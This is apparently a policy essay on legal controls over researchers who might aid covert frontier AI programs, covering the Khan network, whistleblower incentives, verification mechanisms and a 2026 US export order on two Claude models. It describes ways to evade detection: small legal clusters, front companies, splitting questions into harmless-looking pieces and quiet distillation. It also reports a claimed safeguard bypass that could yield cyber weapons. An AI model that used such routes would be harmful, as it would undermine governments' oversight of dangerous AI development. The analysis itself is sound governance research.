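Outsiders learned of the help long after it ended. Inter Press Service reported that the IAEA's evidence included material from a foreign scientist who had worked on the program. An expert's account can therefore be valuable years later if the expert is willing to talk.

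### The Khan network

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan built a network that sold know-how and equipment together. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch firm that served Urenco, a European uranium-enrichment company. He took home designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, along with the names of their suppliers. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of trying to obtain secret information. An appeal court threw out the conviction two years later because prosecutors had not properly served the summons.

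Khan used the designs to build Pakistan's enrichment program. From the late 1980s, he and a group of engineers and businessmen in several countries also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered most of an enrichment plant, including designs, parts and training for its staff.

The laws that applied to A. Q. Khan's nuclear network mostly controlled goods, and the network avoided them by buying parts in countries with weak rules and having others made in Malaysia. Pakistan passed a comprehensive export-control law for nuclear and biological weapons technology only in September 2004, after the network had collapsed. The law covers Pakistanis working abroad and carries up to 14 years in prison.

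Intelligence agencies did the most to end Khan's network. American and British officials followed the shipments with help from informants, reportedly including Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who supervised work at the Malaysian factory. In October 2003 they had a ship diverted to Italy and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its program two months later. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept him under house arrest for five years but did not let foreign investigators question him.

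Khan had given his country the means to build a bomb, and his government never tried him. Whether or not Pakistani leaders approved his sales, they had little wish for him to describe the sales in court. A government that had used a researcher in its own secret AI program would have a similar reason to protect her if she later sold her skills elsewhere.

The network also relied on shipments, which officials could seize. An AI network that sold only advice would have no shipments to seize, although its customers would still need chips.

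### Paying experts to stay

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments tried to give weapons scientists a reason not to sell their knowledge. The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) opened in Moscow in 1994, and a sister centre opened in Kyiv. Both paid scientists to do civilian research, and the ISTC had funded projects for seventeen years when it published its *Annual Report 2011*. Tens of thousands of people took part, though often only part-time. Scher and colleagues note that the United States also passed a law in 1992 offering up to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons scientists.

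In the best-known evaluation, published in 2005, Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so.

This is encouraging, but the survey measured what scientists said they would consider, and few people who consider a move abroad make one. The scientists who won grants may also have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not fully measure.

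Targeting was another weakness. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office examined 97 projects in a similar US Department of Energy program and found that more than half of the scientists paid had not claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. A program for AI researchers could make the same mistake by paying anyone with a machine-learning degree.

Paying AI researchers would also cost more. Modest grants mattered in Russia in the 1990s because many institutes paid their staff late or hardly at all, whereas the best AI researchers can earn millions of dollars a year. If a joint project paid each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top companies $1 million a year, salaries would come to $5 billion a year, which is a lot for a research body but little compared with what the industry spends on chips. A joint project could also let researchers keep doing frontier work,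 which the science centres could not. The people it turned away would need other offers, because they would be the easiest for a covert program to recruit.

### How would anyone find a covert AI program?

Scher's June 2026 paper on verifying research restrictions is the fullest treatment of this problem. It covers governments that hide projects in secret data centres, established companies that break the rules, and academics or other small groups with few resources. Inspectors can start by checking a known company's compliance, but they first have to discover that a hidden project exists.

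The paper sorts 28 possible mechanisms into four groups:

- eight for covert projects, including whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants and sting operations
- twelve for declared organisations, such as resident auditors, automated code review and advance registration of research plans
- five for declared chips, such as checking whether a training run uses unfamiliar methods
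- three for keeping dangerous models, methods and data from spreading

Seventeen of the 28 therefore concern organisations or chips that inspectors already know about. They could still inconvenience a covert program. A secret team might develop a method on a small cluster and then try to rent a large one to apply the method at scale, and a review of the training code could expose it. That review would not catch a team that has a large secret cluster of its own.

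Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. Investigators looking for a nuclear program can search for uranium and special equipment. But AI research leaves little physical trace apart from data centres and chips, so investigators would have to notice people, money and messages.

The small number of experts makes this easier. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development. The lower figure comes from Scher and colleagues, who counted the contributors named in the announcements or technical papers for six models, from OpenAI's GPT-5 to the Chinese model Kimi K2. They found 2,708 and rounded up to about 5,000 to allow for companies that publish no names. The group that matters most may be much smaller. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, estimated in 2025 that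 he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to build a frontier model.

Some research is harder to detect because it needs little computing. About half of the 36 improvements in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight H100 chips. Nine used a negligible number of operations because they only made the same calculation more efficient, although testing some of them still took a lot of hardware.

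Eight H100s cost about $250,000 at 2025 prices. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, so a covert researcher could do this work on a cluster that was legal to own. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

Barnett's figure has limits, and some of these suggest that inspectors could detect a covert program more easily than the figure implies. He counted only reported experiments, so failed attempts are missing, as are the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a program that wanted a frontier model would eventually need a bigger and more visible cluster. The hardware used to develop new methods has also been roughly doubling each year. If that continues, developing a typical improvement in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s.

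| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Thousands to tens of thousands of relevant researchers | Data on named contributors, extended by judgement |
| About half of the improvements needed no more than eight H100s | Data from published papers on open models |
| Small clusters are effectively undetectable | Judgement; Scher did not study detection methods in detail |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence gathering work best | Judgement, supported by examples from other fields |
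| A criminal ban would cut effort to 1–10 percent | An informal guess |

The guess about criminalisation matters most for a person control, but it has the least evidence behind it. Scher cites general research on why people obey the law, but no survey or experiment with AI researchers. Even if he is right, the remaining effort could be enough for a covert program. If the number of people fell in proportion to total effort, between 50 and 500 of the 5,000 technical staff would carry on. They might achieve little if scattered across many small groups, but in one well-funded laboratory they could match or outnumber Luan's core group.

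The estimates also assume that people do most of the work, which may soon stop being true.

### How a person control can help detection

A ban gives people a reason to report recruitment attempts. Without a ban, a researcher who gets a strange job offer from an unnamed foreign company may just decline it. If the work is illegal, she knows that the authorities want to hear about the offer and whom to call.

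Legislators could also require people who have held listed posts at frontier laboratories to report such offers. Former American intelligence staff already have to report certain foreign jobs, but only once they accept them. An AI rule should apply when the offer is made, because people who refuse an offer know about the recruiter and have no reason to conceal it.

If a recruiter approaches 20 researchers, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of reporting the approach, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. With only five researchers, the chance falls to about 41 percent. A careful recruiter would therefore contact few people and choose those least likely to talk, but that would slow the program down and leave it with fewer candidates.

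People who refuse to help a covert program also need protection. A researcher might fear that if she reported the program, a former colleague would lose his job, she would break a confidentiality agreement, or a foreign government would punish her relatives. The draft treaty would offer asylum to informants and their families and void agreements that prevent such reports.

Paying whistleblowers might also help. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a covert AI program might never pay a fine, so a fixed reward would work better.

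Rewards and protection can also attract unreliable informants. Otto Joklik, the Austrian arrested in Switzerland, had worked for Egypt before he told Israel about its plans for new weapons. Israeli defence officials later reviewed the evidence, found no proof that Egypt was developing weapons of mass destruction, and called him a charlatan. The Mossad's director, Isser Harel, resigned in March 1963. Governments should investigate a report of a secret AI laboratory before acting on it.

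### How it can hurt detection

The same ban can keep the people who know most about a covert program from reporting it. A researcher who has worked for the program for a month has already committed a crime. If she begins to fear what it is building, going to the authorities may send her to prison. Her managers can also threaten to expose her if she tries to leave. Heavier penalties deter more people from joining but also give existing members more reason to stay quiet.

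The usual remedy is a promise not to prosecute. In American price-fixing cases, the first company to confess can escape criminal charges. An AI law could offer immunity to the first person who reports a program, and lighter penalties to others who leave by a certain date. Participants would then have to worry that a colleague might report it first.

The Mossad reportedly made such a bargain over Egypt. In 1963 its agents approached Otto Skorzeny, a former SS commando with good contacts among the Germans there, and promised that Israel would leave him alone. According to accounts that Riegler cites, he then got them the scientists' addresses, rocket blueprints and news that work on the guidance system was failing. Many people would find a deal with him repugnant, but it produced information about what the program could do, which threats against the scientists' families did not.

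Immunity granted by one government does not protect an informant whose own government runs the program. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's secret nuclear site, told a British newspaper about it in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison.

Controls on citizens could even give a government that runs a covert program another charge to bring against informants. If the law forbids citizens to share frontier know-how with foreigners, a researcher who shows secret training code to international inspectors would break it. Legislators should therefore explicitly exempt reports to inspectors, and other countries should be ready to take informants in. Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear inspection agreements do not protect informants from their own governments.

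### The risk of repression

Scher warns that bad actors could misuse his mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research if there aren't adequate safeguards. Inspections could also leak secrets, and well-meaning governments could damage unrestricted research by applying the rules badly. He thinks whistleblower channels pose little such risk, but some other mechanisms would need extremely careful design.

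A control on people adds to the danger because officials need to know whom it covers. The draft treaty suggests monitoring the jobs of people who used to do restricted research. Another version, Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also monitor their "whereabouts". A government with such a list could stop a researcher from attending a conference because she had criticised the government, and say it was enforcing the treaty. A duty to report foreign contacts could turn into a duty to inform on colleagues born abroad.

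An official who poses as a recruiter in a sting operation might tempt an unemployed researcher into a crime she would not otherwise have sought out. Researchers who expected stings might also ignore every suspicious offer, including the real ones. Legislators could reduce these risks by limiting the register to job changes, deleting names after a fixed period and letting people challenge their inclusion in court. These safeguards would offer little protection in a country whose courts are not independent of the government.

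## Does the control still work when an AI model can give the help?

A foreign program that cannot hire an experienced American researcher may be able to ask an AI model instead. By late 2026, models did most of the programming at the leading AI laboratories and a growing part of the research. Suppose an engineer at a covert laboratory gives a model the logs from a training run that keeps failing, and the model finds the fault. The laboratory then has the kind of help that Allen Ho's consultants gave, without an expert having to travel, sign a contract or risk prison.

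The work models do inside leading laboratories is only a rough guide to what they could do for a covert program, because those laboratories also employ people who have trained frontier models before. These people choose the problems and notice when a result looks wrong. A team with the same model but without such experienced people might spend months on a bad plan. Still, each task a model can do gives the program one less reason to recruit an outsider.

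In June 2026 the United States restricted help from two AI models for 18 days. Officials were worried about hacking, not AI research, but the episode shows how existing law might apply to help with either.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Commerce often sends such "is informed" letters to chip exporters, usually about particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented.

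Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, recounts the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique essentially amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and had exposed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

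The order also cut off people the government had no reason to fear. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, lost access partway through its evaluation. Rozenshtein, a law professor, warned that barring Anthropic's foreign staff from the models might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A joint international project would have this trouble on a larger scale, because most of its staff would be foreigners, whichever government wrote the rule.

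On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with officials on how it releases future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

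### Is an answer from a model an export?

Commerce cited two legal grounds. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, section 744.22 of the EAR, covers exports that might reach military intelligence organisations in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 744.22 is an odd basis for a worldwide requirement, and the Harvard Law Review essay points out that Commerce did not explain in the letter which military intelligence uses the models served.

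It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. The deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. A user of Fable sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's source code, design or weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with enough chips could use to run a copy). BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

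BIS had also published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside the export rules. Mayer Brown notes that companies had relied on them widely. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use. This suggests that the bill's supporters did not think BIS already had that power.

The government's best argument rests on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A foreign developer can send a model a huge number of questions and copy some of its abilities from the replies, without access to its weights. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this. Officials could argue that supplying answers releases the technology if those answers let a rival reproduce the model's abilities.

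The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes work back from object code to the source code, but giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States is still not a deemed export. The comparison is less useful for customers abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. For them, Anthropic would have to rely on the old opinions about remote use. Distillation also takes a great many questions, so it justifies limiting bulk use more than cutting off someone who asks a few.

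Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Such answers could include code for a cyberattack. They would rarely include help with AI research, because general-purpose AI models are not on the control list. If a foreign laboratory used a model to find out why its chatbot was failing to train, the answer would usually fall outside export law, as the same advice from a person does.

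### The Legion lawsuit

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers and relies on Anthropic's models, challenged the order in federal court in Washington. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the order covered them directly. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime.

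Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute. It also argued that the models and their answers were informational materials. The Berman amendment protects such materials only from sanctions law. Anthropic was not a party to the case.

Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which may have left the judge with nothing to set aside. Legion could argue that Commerce might reimpose the requirement. It is unclear whether the company has pursued the case since.

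Legion called the harm to its business "existential". A company has reason to exaggerate its losses in a complaint, but the claim suggests that losing a model can quickly stop a software team's work.

### Model weights

The Biden administration's earlier AI Diffusion Rule tried to control the model itself. It put the weights of the most powerful closed models (those with unpublished weights) on the control list. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

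The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also covered some foreign models. If a laboratory abroad trained a large enough closed model with controlled American chips, it would have needed American permission to export the weights to many countries. The same would have applied to a version that someone had trained further.

One passage came close to controlling help with training. BIS warned cloud companies about renting computing power to foreign developers outside a group of listed countries. If such a customer trained a controlled model and exported the weights without a licence, the cloud company might have aided a violation. But the warning concerned computing services and did not mention people who give advice.

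The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it, but BIS did not formally remove the entry for model weights until November 2026. The entry was still in the regulations during the dispute over Fable and Mythos, though Commerce did not cite it. The entry would have been of little use against ordinary users, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the model's answers go abroad.

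### Rented chips

The November 2026 rule addresses remote access without declaring that using a distant computer is an export. BIS instead required a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence to serve them. Centres that already had such customers when the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days to get one.

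The limit is a total performance score of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At 40 percent of their full speed, that many chips would complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, in less than six weeks. The rule adds together the scores of data centres that operate as a linked network, but a Chinese company could still rent just under the limit and train a fairly large model.

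The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary and Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes describe new duties for chip exporters, manufacturers and data centres. Neither mentions a new duty for US persons who give technical help. Suppose a Chinese company rents a cluster in Malaysia and hires an American to advise on its training run by video call. The data centre may need a licence, but the American usually will not need one unless the older rules on support for weapons programs and military intelligence apply.

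### Could the law treat the company as the helper?

A rule on technical assistance would avoid the argument about what counts as a release. Section 744.6 applies to US persons, including companies, so an American company that knowingly sold a Chinese military intelligence organisation access to a model would probably need a licence even if it exported no technology. Legislators could write a similar rule for help with frontier training runs.

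Proving what the AI company knew would be the hard part. A consultant usually knows who her client is, but a company with hundreds of millions of users cannot know what each of them is doing. Someone at a covert laboratory could also use a front company or split a revealing problem into harmless-looking questions.

The rule would have to require companies to check the identity of their heaviest users and look for signs of large training runs. Anthropic already keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around its safeguards, and it admits that this hurts it with customers. Searching that data for unauthorised AI research would intrude further and affect many people doing lawful work.

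### How a researcher's help differs from a model's

| | Experienced researcher | Model on an American company's servers | Model on the program's own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret methods | May know those of a former employer | Probably few, if its developer protects them | Probably few, unless someone trains it on them |
| Amount of work | One person's | As much as the customer can buy | As much as the chips allow |
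| Records of the help | Often none | The company may have them | Only the program has them |
| Cutting off the help | Slow, and often impossible abroad | Possible within hours | Requires finding or disabling the chips |
| Chance of a report to the authorities | She may report the program | The company may, if it notices | Very small |

Experienced researchers know much that nobody has written down. Someone who worked on the failed experiments missing from Barnett's catalogue, for example, can tell a new employer which ideas to skip. This matters most for large runs, where testing one bad idea may occupy a cluster for weeks. Researchers can also tell managers which former colleagues to hire.

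These advantages may not last. A model could build up similar experience by running thousands of experiments, and a company could train it on its internal records. The model would then contain more information about the company's methods than any one employee has. If a covert program obtained the model's stolen weights, it would gain much of the expertise it now has to recruit people for.

A foreign program can already get a greater quantity of help from models than from human experts, because it can run many copies at once, at any hour, without salaries or visas. The threat of arrest on a visit home to family deters researchers from going abroad, but it has no equivalent for models.

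A government can stop help from a model on an American company's servers more easily than help from a person. Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos on the day the letter arrived, whereas Daniel Duggan was still fighting extradition nine years after his indictment. But a covert program would have good reason not to send its questions to an American company, and could instead run published or stolen model weights on its own chips.

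Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. Their argument is convincing for models that anyone can download, since no official can recall the copies, but less so for methods that only a few hundred people know.

### What would change the value of a person control?

Legal controls on people who help foreign AI programs would matter less if freely available models could do most of what outside experts do. A program that needed fewer recruits would also be harder to detect, because fewer people could report it. If each person independently has a one-in-ten chance of reporting an offer, approaching two people instead of five cuts the chance of at least one report from about 41 percent to 19 percent.

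The control could matter more if models still needed expert direction. A researcher who knew which experiments were worth running could have hundreds of copies of a model run them, which would once have taken a large staff. Each recruit would then be worth more to the foreign program, and keeping even one away could delay it longer.

How well the control works would also depend on what governments let companies publish. If a joint project did not share its best models and methods, models outside the project would contain less and less of what its staff knew. A former employee could then give a covert program better help than it could get from any model available to it. The same employee could add much less if companies kept publishing models close to the frontier.

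The law would also have to cover new kinds of help. A former employee might set up a system of models that plans and runs a covert program's experiments, without ever advising on a training run herself. She might also show the program how to distil a restricted model without attracting attention. A definition of technical assistance limited to particular training runs could miss both kinds of help, so the rule for people who have held listed posts should explicitly include both.
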